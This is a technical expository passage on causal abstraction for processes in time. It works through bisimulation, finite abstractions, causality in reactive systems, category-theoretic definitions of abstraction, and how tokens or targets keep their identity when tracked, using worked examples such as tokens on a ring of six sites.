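We can apply this to the ring of six sites, labelling each tick "rest" or "step". The pattern of occupied sites doesn't determine token A's position, so no map on states can track A. But we can use the tree of all the fine model's histories as the third system. One map sends each history to its last pattern, and Joyal and colleagues prove that maps of this kind are always open. The other map is $\tau$, which computes A's position by counting steps. After any history, A can rest or advance and the tokens can rest or step, so $\tau$ is also open. A map on histories can therefore match every possible continuation even when no suitable map on states exists.

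Openness doesn't show that we are following the right token, because the map that follows B is open too. The two maps differ only in where they place the token at the start.

The definition of abstraction on trajectories needs a condition on how histories continue. With an adapted map, cutting a fine history short and then mapping it gives the same result as mapping it and then cutting it short, a property that category theorists call naturality. Any continuation of a fine history therefore maps to a continuation of its coarse image. But the coarse image may also have continuations that no continuation of the fine history maps to. Openness rules this out, though it constrains only which continuations are possible, not how probable they are. Requiring the probabilities to match too gives a condition like strong lumpability, applied to histories instead of states.

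### How far does branching correspond to intervention?

Noll and Thiemann prove that bisimilar processes stay bisimilar if we block or rename actions in the same way in both, or run each alongside the same third process, such as a customer or an experimenter. So anyone who acts on two bisimilar systems only through their actions, for example by inserting coins, pressing buttons or blocking these actions, faces the same possibilities in both. The result covers every intervention that selects among continuations the system already offers.

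Causal interventions can also override a mechanism, and bisimulation has no operation for that. Suppose pressing a switch lights lamp A, and lamp B lights a second later. In one wiring A triggers B, and in the other the switch triggers B through a timer. Both systems go through the same sequence (press, A lights, B lights), so they are bisimilar. If we disconnect A and hold it dark, B stays dark in the first wiring but lights in the second. Blocking the action "A lights" doesn't reproduce this difference, because in both transition systems B can light only after A has, so both stop after the press.

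A modeller could add "hold A dark" and all its effects to each system as an extra action. The enlarged systems wouldn't be bisimilar, which is the right result. But the modeller would need a causal model to know those effects, so bisimulation can check overrides only after something else has supplied their effects. Joyal and colleagues also consider histories that record which events depend on which, instead of listing events in order. These histories can separate the two wirings, again because the modeller has already specified the dependence.

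Bisimilarity also depends on how actions are labeled, which matters for following individual objects. Noll and Thiemann compare a counter, which tracks how many of $n$ identical resources are in use, with $n$ separate units that are each free or in use. The map that counts the busy units is open, so the two systems are bisimilar, even though the counter doesn't record *which* units are busy. Bisimilarity doesn't require this information because the actions are labeled only "get" and "put", without naming a unit. If Ana cares about one particular unit, she needs labels that identify it.

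### Trajectories that the real system can't follow

Control engineers often require matching in only one direction. *Proving Abstractions of Dynamical Systems through Numerical Simulations* (Mitra, 2014) calls one model an abstraction of another if every observable behaviour of the detailed model is also a behaviour of the abstract one. The abstract model may have more behaviours. In a looser version, each detailed trajectory only has to stay within some distance of an abstract trajectory, but the abstract model may still have trajectories that are far from every detailed one.

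To build a *finite abstraction*, engineers usually divide a continuous state space into cells. The abstraction can move from one cell to another if at least one point in the first cell moves into the second. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) gives an example in which the system squares a number between 0 and 1 at each tick, and the cells are five intervals of width 0.2. Numbers between 0.6 and 0.8 have squares between 0.36 and 0.64, so the fourth cell leads to the second, the third and itself.

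The abstraction can therefore stay in the fourth cell forever. A real trajectory stays there for at most two ticks in a row, because any number below 0.8 is below 0.41 after two squarings. An abstract trajectory like this one is called spurious, because each step is possible for some number but no single number takes all of them.

The abstraction simulates the real system, as the menu machine simulates the lottery machine, but the map from numbers to cells isn't open. This is fine for many purposes, such as checking safety. If no abstract trajectory enters an unsafe cell, no real one does either, and spurious trajectories can only cause false alarms. But we can't use the abstraction to tell what is *possible* from a given state, just as we can't use the menu machine to tell whether we can get tea from the lottery machine after paying.

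Smaller cells usually reduce the problem, but the abstraction then needs more of them. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer prove a lower bound on how many cells any abstraction needs for a given accuracy. To measure accuracy, they take the abstract trajectory that strays furthest from the real one for each starting point and average the squared gap over time. They then average over starting points. In $n$ dimensions, halving the typical gap multiplies the bound by $2^n$, which is about a thousand in ten dimensions.

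Longer trajectories can be costly too. The *doubling map* doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so small differences double at every tick. For trajectories of $l$ values, the best abstraction with $N$ cells has an average squared gap of

$$\frac{7\,(4^l-1)}{36\,l\,N^2}$$

whenever $N$ is a multiple of $2^{l-1}$. With 64 cells, the typical gap over five values is just under 0.1. Over ten values, even 1,024 cells leave a gap of 0.14. By contrast, if every trajectory quickly approaches the same resting point, a finite abstraction can be as accurate as we like over arbitrarily long runs.

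Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer also tried uniform grids of up to a million cells on a three-dimensional system. The error was generally about 100 times their lower bound, so either there are much better ways to divide the state space or the bound is loose for that system. Their theorems cover deterministic systems without inputs, and they leave systems with inputs to future work. It is therefore still unknown how many more cells an abstraction needs when it must also get interventions right.

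### Causes as properties of whole trajectories

If causation depends on what else could have happened, we shouldn't be able to find it by inspecting trajectories one at a time. *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for systems that receive inputs and produce outputs indefinitely. Its causes and effects are *trace properties*, meaning sets of trajectories, such as all those in which a user requests access at some time.

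The proof uses two small systems, which we can picture as alarms. One has no button and sounds from the second tick on. The other does the same unless somebody presses its button at the first tick. If nobody presses it, the absence of a press is a cause of the noise in the alarm with a button, but not in the one without. Yet every trajectory of the alarm without a button is also a trajectory of the alarm with one, so any property shared by all trajectories of the alarm with a button also holds for all trajectories of the other. No such property can therefore be true of a system exactly when the absence of a press is a cause. To establish a cause, we have to compare trajectories with each other.

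Coenen and colleagues call a property of the inputs a cause of a property of the outputs, on a given trajectory, if three conditions hold. First, both properties are true of that trajectory. Second, the effect can fail to occur under each of the closest input sequences that lack the cause. Third, no narrower property meets the first two conditions.

When trajectories are infinite, there may be no "closest" one. Suppose a user requests access at every tick and keeps being granted it. To stop this, we would have to remove all but finitely many requests. However many we keep, we could keep one more, so there is no smallest change. Coenen and colleagues therefore let the measure of distance depend on the proposed cause.

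The second condition also allows a limited kind of override. In one example, a user requests a shared resource at two successive ticks, and only the first request has any effect. If we remove the first request, the second takes effect and the user still gets access, so the first doesn't seem to be a cause. At the tick when the new grant would appear, the definition lets us reset the system's output and state to their actual values. This removes the grant, so the first request counts as a cause. The override breaks the system's own rules, which bisimulation never does, but it can only restore values from the actual trajectory.

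*Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024), a later paper, deals with systems that run in continuous time, where a delay can also be a cause. It builds an automaton that repeats the original run except at the suspected events, where any action or delay may occur, and then combines this automaton with the system's dynamics.

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, ask instead what would have been enough to produce the effect. In their example, a system grants every request from user 1, and user 1 makes one at every tick. "User 1 always makes requests" is sufficient for user 1 to get access at some time, but so is "user 1 makes a request at some time", which is more general. They prove that there is always exactly one most general sufficient reason and that a finite automaton can recognise it. The 2022 definition has no such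 guarantee, because every candidate cause may contain a narrower one that also works.

However, the most general reason can't single out what mattered in a particular run, because it is the same for every run in which the effect occurs. If two properties are each sufficient for an effect, then "one or the other" is too, so the most general reason contains every input trajectory that produces the effect. It does make a good coarse variable, with one value for input trajectories that produce the effect and another for those that don't. Setting this variable has the same result however we do it, unlike raising total cholesterol, but the variable works only for the effect that defines it.

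## How does category theory define causal abstraction, and can the definition cover time?

Consistency, lumpability and adaptedness all require two procedures to give the same result, such as intervening then summarising and summarising then intervening. Category theory, a branch of mathematics, studies such agreement in general, and several researchers have used it to define causal abstraction for many kinds of model at once.

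A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow ends where another begins, they compose into a single arrow. For causal models whose variables have finitely many values, each object is a set of values, and an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ is a table that gives the probability of each value of $Y$ for each value of $X$. Composing two tables means summing over the values in between. An ordinary function is a table containing only 0s and 1s. Lorenz and Tull use this category for their causal models, along with operations that copy or discard a value.

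### A two-variable example

A causal graph with a single arrow from treatment to outcome contains no numbers. A *functor* supplies them by assigning a set of values to each variable and a probability table to each mechanism, so that the table for a composite diagram is the composite of the tables for its parts. A causal model is then a functor from a diagram of variables and mechanisms to the category of probability tables.

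Here is an invented fine model:

| Treatment | Well | Mildly ill | Severely ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tablets | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Syrup | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Without any intervention, half the patients take nothing, 30% take tablets and 20% take syrup. The coarse model has the same graph but only distinguishes untreated from treated patients and well from ill ones. In this model, half the patients are treated, and the chance of being well is 0.2 without treatment and 0.7 with it.

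One value map, $\tau_T$, merges tablets and syrup into "treated", and another, $\tau_O$, merges the two kinds of illness. Such a family of maps is a *natural transformation* if it commutes with every arrow. For the fine mechanism $f$ and the coarse mechanism $g$, this means

$$\tau_O\circ f=g\circ\tau_T,$$

where we read each side from right to left. For a patient on tablets, the left side gives a 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 chance of being ill, and so does the right side. The two sides also agree for syrup and for no treatment, and the value maps turn the fine proportions of treatments into the coarse ones.

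The two medicines still have different effects, since patients on syrup never become severely ill. That difference doesn't matter here because the coarse outcome doesn't include severity. But if syrup cured only 60% of patients, "treated" would be ambiguous in the same way as a change in total cholesterol.

### Queries, downward and upward

People use causal models to answer many questions, so Lorenz and Tull attach a list of *queries* to each model. A query is a process, with inputs and outputs, that the model can compute. The simplest query gives the outputs that result from the model's own inputs. An *abstract do-query* deletes a variable's mechanism and makes the variable an input. A *concrete do-query* also sets that input to a specific value.

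An abstraction matches fine queries $Q_L$ with coarse queries $Q_H$ and requires

$$\tau\circ Q_L=Q_H\circ\tau$$

for every matched pair. In a *downward* abstraction, each coarse query picks out one fine query that carries it out. In our example, the coarse query "set the treatment" picks out the fine query "set the treatment", and the equation compares whole tables. In an *upward* abstraction, fine queries translate to coarse ones, so "give tablets" and "give syrup" both become "treat". As before, every coarse query must be the translation of some fine one.

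A downward abstraction between abstract queries gives an upward one between concrete queries, as long as every coarse value comes from some fine value. Lorenz and Tull think downward abstraction is the more natural default, although researchers have usually stated their definitions in the upward form. With suitable queries, their framework covers most of the earlier definitions:

| Kind of abstraction | What the queries do | Direction |
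|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Set whole blocks of variables | Downward |
| Interchange | Set variables to values they would take on other inputs | Downward |
| Counterfactual | Compare outcomes of several interventions under the same noise | Downward |
| Exact transformation | Carry out any listed intervention | Upward |
| Distributed | Set quantities spread over many fine variables | Upward |

Interchange abstractions suit neural networks, where an arbitrary combination of internal values might never occur in practice. Distributed abstractions re-encode the fine variables without losing information, then group the re-encoded variables into blocks. Wentworth's scrambled list seems to have this form, because we can unscramble it reversibly if we keep the variable that records the scrambling.

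This version of exact transformation differs slightly from the original in that the value map must be onto and the intervention map doesn't have to preserve order. Lorenz and Tull suggest replacing the order condition with a stronger one. Performing two interventions in sequence and then translating the result should match translating each one and performing the translations in sequence, and "do nothing" must translate to "do nothing". This rules out both bad examples that led Rubenstein and colleagues to require an order. It would also suit processes in time, where people often intervene more than once.

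### Matching mechanisms one at a time

A single query can involve many mechanisms, so matching queries doesn't guarantee that the individual mechanisms match. In a *mechanism-level* abstraction, each coarse mechanism also corresponds to a diagram of fine mechanisms, and the value maps commute with each mechanism separately. If the maps commute with two neighbouring mechanisms, they also commute with the composite of the two, so checking each mechanism is enough to guarantee the right answer to every abstract do-query. Lorenz and Tull show that this kind of abstraction can be defined without mentioning interventions.

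Some constructive abstractions don't meet the stronger standard. In one of their examples, $W$ determines $Z$, which determines both $X$ and $Y$. The coarse model leaves out $Z$ and has arrows from $W$ to $X$ and from $W$ to $Y$. The coarse mechanisms for $X$ and $Y$ each include $Z$'s mechanism, so the assembled diagram runs it twice, while the fine model runs it once. If $Z$'s mechanism is deterministic, both runs give the same result, and the duplication is harmless as long as the rules for comparing diagrams take this into account. If it is random, the two runs could differ. Putting $Z$ in the same block as $W$ avoids the problem.

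The general test uses only the graph. For each coarse variable, we collect every fine variable that can influence its block without going through the blocks of its direct causes. If no two of these collections overlap, a constructive abstraction works at the mechanism level. For deterministic models, it is enough that no collection contains part of another variable's block. The example with 99 voters passes both tests. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether most useful abstractions pass them.

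### A definition that needed a repair

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, had already defined causal abstraction as a natural transformation. Their definition uses diagrams in which each mechanism appears at most once. They claimed that each choice of variables to set and variables to observe has exactly one such diagram, and that this diagram gives the effect of the intervention.

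Lorenz and Tull found a counterexample with two variables, which we can apply to the medicines. One diagram takes a treatment as input and feeds it into the outcome mechanism, so a patient on tablets has a 0.7 chance of being well. A second diagram discards the treatment it receives, assigns a new one in the usual proportions, and feeds that into the outcome mechanism, so the chance of being well is 0.45 whatever the input. Both diagrams lead from treatment to outcome and use each mechanism at most once, but only the first describes the effect of setting the treatment.

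The definition can be repaired by allowing only diagrams that never regenerate a variable they received as an input. These diagrams don't form a category, because joining two of them can produce one that isn't allowed. For example, "discard the treatment" and "find the usual distribution of outcomes" are each allowed, but joining them produces the faulty diagram above. Lorenz and Tull therefore treat the allowed diagrams as a list of queries. With this change, Englberger and Dhami's definition describes mechanism-level abstractions in which no mechanism runs twice. It is narrower than they claimed, because it excludes some constructive abstractions, such as one that leaves out a constant that two other variables depend on.

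Englberger and Dhami also propose a second kind of abstraction, with maps that go from coarse values to fine ones. Each map $\epsilon$ takes a coarse value and picks one of its fine values at random, in fixed proportions. The condition becomes

$$f\circ\epsilon_T=\epsilon_O\circ g.$$

In the example, $\epsilon_T$ gives a treated patient tablets 60% of the time and syrup 40% of the time. The condition then requires the same share of ill patients to be severely ill among the treated and the untreated. It narrowly fails, because the share is 40% among treated patients and 37.5% among untreated ones. The original definition merges values that have the same effects, while the reversed one merges values whose proportions don't depend on their causes.

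Otsuka and Saigo (2022), in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models*, also use natural transformations, but their map between graphs goes from the fine graph to the coarse one. Englberger and Dhami object that this makes it hard to merge variables. Suppose we merge the chain $A\to B\to C$ into one variable that holds all three values. The map for $A$ would have to produce the values of $B$ and $C$ from the value of $A$ alone, which is generally impossible if $B$ and $C$ involve chance. They also argue that the definition can't leave out $B$, because no suitable map between the graphs exists. One does exist if an arrow may collapse to a point, as in their merging example, because we can then send $B$ to $C$. But keeping the values of $C$ unchanged would then require $C$ to be a deterministic function of $B$, so the objection mostly holds. Lorenz and Tull consider Otsuka and Saigo's definition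 better suited to deciding whether two models are equivalent.

### How errors add up

Few real abstractions are exact, and modellers often simplify a model in stages. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, prove that the total error of two successive abstractions is at most the sum of their separate errors.

We can see why by measuring error as the largest difference between the two routes in the probability of any event. Let $f$, $g$ and $h$ be matching mechanisms in a fine, an intermediate and a coarse model. If $\tau_1$ has error at most $e_1$ and $\tau_2$ has error at most $e_2$, then

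$$d(\tau_2\tau_1f,\ h\tau_2\tau_1)\le d(\tau_2\tau_1f,\ \tau_2g\tau_1)+d(\tau_2g\tau_1,\ h\tau_2\tau_1)\le e_1+e_2.$$

The first inequality compares both routes with a third that passes through the intermediate model. The second holds because summarising two distributions never increases the distance between them.

The same argument works along a trajectory. If a coarse model makes an error of at most $e$ in each step, its error in the state after $n$ steps is at most $ne$. An error of 0.001 per step therefore gives a bound of 0.1 after 100 steps, which is still useful, but a bound of 1 after 1,000 steps, which guarantees nothing. The true error may be much smaller than the bound. In the three-state chain from earlier, the memoryless model that always gives a 0.5 chance of leaving the group G has an error of 0.4 in a single step from state a. After two steps the bound is 0.8, but the true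 error in the chance of being in G is 0.24.

### One value map for each variable

A natural transformation contains one value map for each coarse variable, and that map must work in every query. As in the earlier definitions, the variables are fixed in advance, in this case because a functor needs a diagram to start from.

These restrictions remain in theories that include continuous time. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) uses a *causal space*, which is a probability space with a fixed set of indices and, for each group of indices, a rule that gives the probabilities for the whole system after someone sets the values in that group. The indices can be moments in time, and there can be infinitely many, so a causal space can describe a process in continuous time and interventions on it.

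Their abstractions combine a value map, which may be random, with a function $\rho$ from fine indices to coarse ones, and must satisfy the usual consistency condition. The value at a coarse index may depend only on the fine indices that $\rho$ sends there. A modeller can use $\rho$ to combine seven days into one week. But $\rho$ sends each fine index to only one coarse index, so it can't support a map that tracks a token, which needs the first tick to determine the token's position at both tick 5 and tick 6.

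*Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller diagram, with one object for all the noise, one for all the outcomes, and a single arrow between them. An abstraction needs only one square to commute. The outcome object could hold a whole trajectory, so the commuting condition alone would allow a value map that uses all of it. However, the paper's definition also assigns each relevant fine variable to a single coarse variable. The diagram doesn't show how one tick leads to the next, and consistency under interventions is a separate requirement.

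### Unrolling the diagram

The simplest way to add time is to draw a separate variable for each tick, with arrows from earlier ticks to later ones. This unrolled diagram has no loops, so the definitions of Englberger and Dhami and of Lorenz and Tull, which both exclude loops, apply to it directly. The diagram also allows interventions at any tick. Lorenz and Tull leave models with loops to future work and mention systems that settle over time as one reason to study them.

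If the rules stay the same over time and we use the same value map at every tick, we need to check only one step. For a Markov chain, the ordinary condition $\tau\circ f=g\circ\tau$ is then strong lumpability, and the reversed condition of Englberger and Dhami gives a form of weak lumpability. The earlier chain, in which states 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4, meets the reversed condition but not the ordinary one. If we choose between states 1 and 2 with equal probability, all four states are equally likely one step later. We get the same distribution by flipping a coin to pick the group and then choosing equally within it. Putting the system in the first group therefore has a definite meaning in this model only if it means choosing between states 1 and 2 at random, with equal probability.

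Unrolling alone doesn't let us follow a token around the ring when coin flips decide the moves, because the pattern at one tick isn't enough to locate A. If both tokens stepped at every tick, we could place A at site 4 at tick 4, since we may use a different value map at each tick.

We could instead use one value map from the whole sequence of patterns to the whole sequence of positions. Lorenz and Tull require value maps to be onto, but this one can't be if the coarse model has a separate position variable for each tick. The ring has three possible patterns and A has six possible positions, so over $n$ ticks there are only $3^n$ sequences of patterns to cover $6^n$ sequences of positions. Most of those position sequences involve jumps that A can't make, but the map must still cover them because separate variables allow every combination of values.

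It works better to let each fine variable hold a history. Let $H_t$ be the record of occupied sites up to tick $t$, and let $A_t$ be A's position, with only the positions that A could have reached by then as its values. Each $A_t$ now has its own block, containing just $H_t$. Whatever the history, A rests or advances with equal chances, so the following square commutes:

$$\begin{array}{ccc}H_t&\longrightarrow&H_{t+1}\\ \downarrow&&\downarrow\\ A_t&\longrightarrow&A_{t+1}\end{array}$$

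This satisfies even the mechanism-level condition. Lorenz and Tull don't discuss this construction, but it uses nothing beyond their definitions.

An intervention that sets $H_2$ to a chosen history would rewrite the record of ticks 0 and 1, which nobody can do to real tokens. A realistic intervention can only add a new entry. This isn't a do-intervention on $H_2$, because the result depends on $H_1$. But Lorenz and Tull also allow interventions that replace one mechanism with another, as long as they don't create a loop. For example, making both tokens step at tick 2 adds one step to the fine record and moves A forward by one site in the coarse model.

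"Delete the token at site 0" now has a translation too. In the fine model, it adds a pattern in which site 0 is empty. In the coarse model, it becomes the rule "remove A if A is at site 0". This works if $A_t$ has a value for "removed" and the record shows the deletion clearly. The drawback of keeping whole histories is their number. The ring has more than a million possible histories after 20 ticks, even without deletions.

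### Assigning trajectories to intervals

Time can also be built into the structure. Schultz, Spivak and Vasilakopoulou (2020), in *Dynamical Systems and Sheaves*, describe a system by assigning to each length of time the set of trajectories it can follow for that long. Any trajectory can be restricted to a shorter interval, which gives a trajectory of that shorter length. If one trajectory ends where another begins, the two join into exactly one longer trajectory. A structure with these properties is called a *sheaf*, and it can describe discrete time, continuous time, or a mixture of smooth motion and sudden jumps.

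The natural definition of an abstraction is then a family of maps, one for each length of time, that commute with restriction. This means that summarising a trajectory and then taking part of it gives the same result as taking that part and then summarising it.

This is too strict for our purpose. The intervals inside a trajectory include ones that start late, and even single instants. If we restrict a trajectory of the ring to its last instant, only the final pattern remains, and that isn't enough to locate A. In discrete time, a family of maps that commutes with all restrictions is just a map on states and single steps, because joining the steps determines the map on every longer trajectory.

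We can keep the history by requiring only that the map be adapted, meaning that it commutes with restrictions that cut off the *end* of a trajectory. But then we can't start at an arbitrary moment and say where A is unless we also know which token was A at that moment.

Schultz and colleagues' theory includes systems with inputs and outputs, which can be wired together. An outside agent can choose an input trajectory, but to override an internal mechanism, the modeller has to add an input for that purpose or replace a component. No published work seems to connect this theory with causal abstraction. Doing so would require a rule for matching replacements in the fine system to replacements in the coarse one.

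### Trajectories as maps from a clock

*Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems* (Myers, 2021) treats a trajectory as a map between systems. The simplest discrete clock has states 0, 1, 2 and so on, each leading to the next. A map from this clock to another system chooses a state for each tick so that each chosen state leads to the next one, and these states form a trajectory. A map from a clock with one state picks out a state that never changes. A map from a clock that returns to its start after six ticks picks out a motion that repeats every six ticks.

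A map from a fine system to a coarse one turns each fine trajectory into a coarse trajectory, because we can apply it after the clock's map into the fine system. Steady states, cycles and other kinds of behaviour all carry over in this way. But the map between the systems is still defined on states.

A deterministic version of the ring shows what this rules out. If both tokens step at every tick, the pattern of occupied sites repeats every three ticks and A's position every six, so no map of systems leads from the patterns to the positions. A map does exist in the other direction, and it discards the information about which token is A. The endless clock also maps to both systems, and these two maps together pair the pattern at each tick with A's position at that tick. The clock plays the role here that the tree of histories played for open maps.

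Myers's systems can also have inputs, and another kind of map describes how to connect the variables of one system to the inputs of another. As in Schultz and colleagues' account, this covers interventions that act through an input, but not ones that override a mechanism with no input. No published work seems to link this account to causal abstraction either.

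## How can an object keep its identity along a trajectory when states do not record it?

On the ring of six sites, each pattern of occupied sites corresponds to two labelled arrangements. The pattern {0, 3}, for example, corresponds to (0, 3) and (3, 0), where the first number is A's site and the second is B's. Erasing the labels turns both arrangements into the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't determine which site A occupies.

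A step between patterns does. No token moves more than one site per tick, so when the pattern changes from {0, 3} to {1, 4}, the token at 0 must have gone to 1. The arrangement (0, 3) can therefore lead only to (1, 4), and (3, 0) only to (4, 1). If we know the arrangement at the start, we can work out all the later ones:

$$\begin{array}{ccccccc}(0,3)&\to&(1,4)&\to&(2,5)&\to&(3,0)\\ \downarrow&&\downarrow&&\downarrow&&\downarrow\\ \{0,3\}&\to&\{1,4\}&\to&\{2,5\}&\to&\{0,3\}\end{array}$$

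Mathematicians call the upper path a *lift* of the lower one. As long as the tokens stay apart, every path of patterns has exactly one lift from a given start. The lower path is a closed loop that ends at the pattern where it began, but its lift ends with A and B exchanged. Every loop permutes the labels (possibly leaving them all in place), and following one loop after another combines their permutations, so following this loop twice puts A and B back where they started.

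We can tell from these permutations when a map on states would have been enough. Suppose the system can always return to its starting pattern. If some loop moves A to a different site, the same pattern occurs with A at two different sites, so no map on states can follow A. If no loop moves A, any two paths from the start to the same pattern put A at the same site, so a map on states is enough. Otherwise, we could extend both paths by the same route back to the start, and at least one of the resulting loops would move A. For example, if two tokens on a straight track can't pass each other, no loop moves either one, because the left-hand token always stays on the left.

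We can tell whether two cups sliding around on a table have swapped places from how far the line from one to the other has turned. When the cups again occupy the original two places, the line has turned by a whole number of half-turns, and the cups have swapped if that number is odd. Small detours don't change this number unless the cups collide, so we don't need to know the exact paths.

### Gaps in the record

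We do need to look often enough. Suppose A starts at site 0, coin flips decide the moves as before, and we look only every third tick:

| Steps taken in three ticks | Chance | Occupied sites | A's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | {0, 3} | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | {1, 4} | 1 |
| 2 | 3/8 | {2, 5} | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | {0, 3} | 3 |

If we see {0, 3} again, A is equally likely to be at either site, and no later observation will tell us which. This happens in a quarter of our observations, so the chance of still knowing where A is after ten of them is about 6%. If we look every second tick, we don't lose track of A, because zero, one and two steps all lead to different patterns.

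Software that follows athletes in sports broadcasts has the same trouble when a player leaves the picture. *ARC-SORT* (Adari, 2026) reports that in football clips, 64% of identity errors came after gaps of more than 20 frames, nearly all of them because the player had gone out of view. Trackers usually reject a match across a gap if the player's earlier motion makes it implausible. But once the path is missing, identity has to come from something in the state. Adari dropped the motion rule for long gaps and matched players by appearance alone, which raised a standard accuracy score by 4.9 points out of 100.

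### When two tokens meet

Now suppose each token can move one site in either direction, and two tokens can share a site. The occupied sites are {2, 4}, then {3}, then {2, 4} again. Token A, which started at 2, may have passed through B and ended at 4 or bounced back to 2, so the same fine trajectory has two coarse readings.

Lifting fails here because only one labelled arrangement, (3, 3), stands above {3}. The lifts that start from (2, 4) and (4, 2) both reach it, and either arrangement can follow. Further meetings make things worse. If the tokens pass through each other with probability $p$ at each meeting, independently, the chance that A is on its original side after $m$ meetings is

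$$\tfrac12\big(1+(1-2p)^m\big).$$

With $p=0.1$, this is 0.9 after one meeting, 0.66 after five and 0.55 after ten. Repeated meetings are also difficult for real trackers. *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (2026) tested ways of following two drones with a laser scanner, and the most ambiguous flights were those in which the drones stayed within 3 metres of each other and crossed repeatedly.

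One response is to record more in the fine state. If it includes velocities, then when the tokens meet it contains one moving right and one moving left, so two arrangements again correspond to it. If velocities can't change suddenly, A keeps moving right and ends at 4. But if the tokens can bounce like identical billiard balls, they swap velocities when they do, and the record is the same as if they had passed through each other. So recording velocities helps only if a law rules out sudden reversals. A permanent scratch on one token would distinguish the two without such a law.

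Finer timing reduces the ambiguity. An event camera reports brightness changes at each pixel as they happen, instead of taking whole frames. *Asynchronous Multi-Object Tracking with an Event Camera* (2025) describes an algorithm that used one to follow a swarm of bees and kept every track when two bees crossed and briefly shared a position. Timing alone couldn't have separated them at that moment, so the algorithm must have used other information, such as their motion before and after.

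Alternatively, the value map could return both readings, perhaps with probabilities. It would have to keep them as whole arrangements, (2, 4) and (4, 2), because separate lists of possible sites for A and B would also allow both tokens to be at site 2.

Later evidence may then show which reading is correct, unless the tokens are identical. When two athletes cross and exchanging their identities would barely change the matching score, Adari's tracker marks the pair as uncertain and stores what each looked like beforehand. It then compares those appearances with how the athletes look afterwards and makes at most one swap, 30 frames after the last ambiguous moment. This added 1.0 point to the accuracy score on each of two test sets. The output is still adapted, since the label at each frame depends only on frames up to then, but the labels may be wrong until the tracker makes the swap.

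We could also say there is no fact about which token is A after the meeting, and leave the value map undefined from then on. This seems right if the fine model is complete and contains only occupied sites, because nothing in such a world could make one reading true rather than the other. If the model is a partial record of a richer world, like a radar log of two aircraft, there is a fact that the record omits, and it is more appropriate to assign each reading a probability.

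### Interchangeable tokens and tokens with a history

A *Petri net* is a diagram of places, which hold tokens, and transitions. When a transition fires, it consumes tokens from some places and creates tokens in others. Computer scientists have argued for decades about a similar choice here: whether it matters which token a transition consumes when a place holds two and the transition takes only one.

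Van Glabbeek and Plotkin (2009), in *Configuration Structures, Event Structures and Petri Nets*, give an example that we can picture as a shelf. The shelf holds one cup, a potter can add another, and a customer can take one. Under the *individual token* reading, the sale depends on the potter if the customer takes the new cup but not if the customer takes the old one. Under the *collective token* reading, only the number of cups on the shelf matters. One cup was already enough for the sale, so the sale never depends on the potter.

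If we stop the potter, the customer still gets a cup, which agrees with the collective reading. But a customer who would have taken the new cup goes home with a different one. A coarse model that contains only the sale can therefore treat the cups as interchangeable, but a model that contains a particular cup can't. *Reversible Computation in Petri Nets* (2021) similarly recommends the collective reading for systems that allocate identical resources.

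Van Glabbeek and Plotkin note that the readings agree if no place ever holds more than one token. Even then, a token's causal history isn't quite the same as its identity. If a single transition moves both tokens on the ring, it consumes the tokens at 0 and 3 and creates tokens at 1 and 4. Each new token then has both old ones in its history, so the net doesn't determine which new token is A. We could give each token its own transition, but the net would need some other way to make them move together.

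Treating tokens as interchangeable is also difficult. *On Causal Semantics of Petri Nets* (van Glabbeek, Goltz and Schicke, 2011) starts from the idea that a net with no real choices should have only one complete run. The individual reading breaks this rule because it counts taking one cup and taking the other as two different runs. An earlier proposal by Best and Devillers merges runs that differ only in which token a transition took. But van Glabbeek and colleagues describe a net with three possible first moves, only two of which can happen, where this method merges all the complete runs into one and so hides a real choice. They prove that the method works for a class of nets in which such cases don't arise, but knew of no solution for nets in general.

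*From Type to Token* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza, 2026) uses individual tokens to represent what a treatment does to one particular person, rather than its average effect over a population. It translates a causal model with yes-or-no variables into a Petri net, where a token in a place means that the corresponding variable is true of that person. An intervention adds or removes a token and disables the transitions that would normally produce it. The effect of the treatment is the difference between the outcomes the net can reach with and without the treatment.

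This definition depends on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. If a patient could recover with or without treatment, the effect is zero, even if treatment raises the chance of recovery from 10% to 90%. Delbianco and colleagues leave probabilities to a separate statistical method. They also assume each place holds at most one token. The two readings agree in that case, so their results don't seem to need the individual reading. The whole pattern of tokens represents one person, so there are never two people to tell apart in the net.

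### Tracking whole trajectories

Radar engineers have to follow aircraft that look identical on a screen. García-Fernández, Svensson and Morelande (2016), in *Multiple target tracking based on sets of trajectories*, ask how likely it is that the same plane was in city A earlier and is in city B now. The probabilities of where planes are at each moment aren't enough to work this out, because they don't link one moment to the next.

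The usual remedy is to give each target an invisible label when it first appears. García-Fernández and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Two targets, a and b, appear at the same time and from the same distribution. The radar detects both perfectly at every step, and they never swap positions, so the two trajectories are certain, but nothing determines which one is a. A filter that calculates the labelled positions separately for each step therefore gives both labellings equal probability every time. If we join these separate results by label, a may seem to jump back and forth between the two trajectories.

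We can avoid this by calculating the probability of the whole labelled sequence, but in this example the formula has $2^{k+1}$ terms for $k$ steps, or 64 for five steps. García-Fernández and colleagues drop the labels and treat the set of trajectories as the unknown. Each trajectory consists of a starting time, a length and a list of states. The formula then has two terms, one for each order in which we can list the same pair. We can still ask about a particular target by describing it as "the one that was at this position at step 1".

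They also ran a simulation with 10 targets over 150 steps. The simulated sensor missed a target 10% of the time and produced 70 false detections per step on average. They compared their filter with a standard labelled one over 100 runs:

| Average error (root mean square) | Sets of trajectories | Labelled filter |
|---|---|---|
| Switched tracks | 0.63–0.66 | 2.32 |
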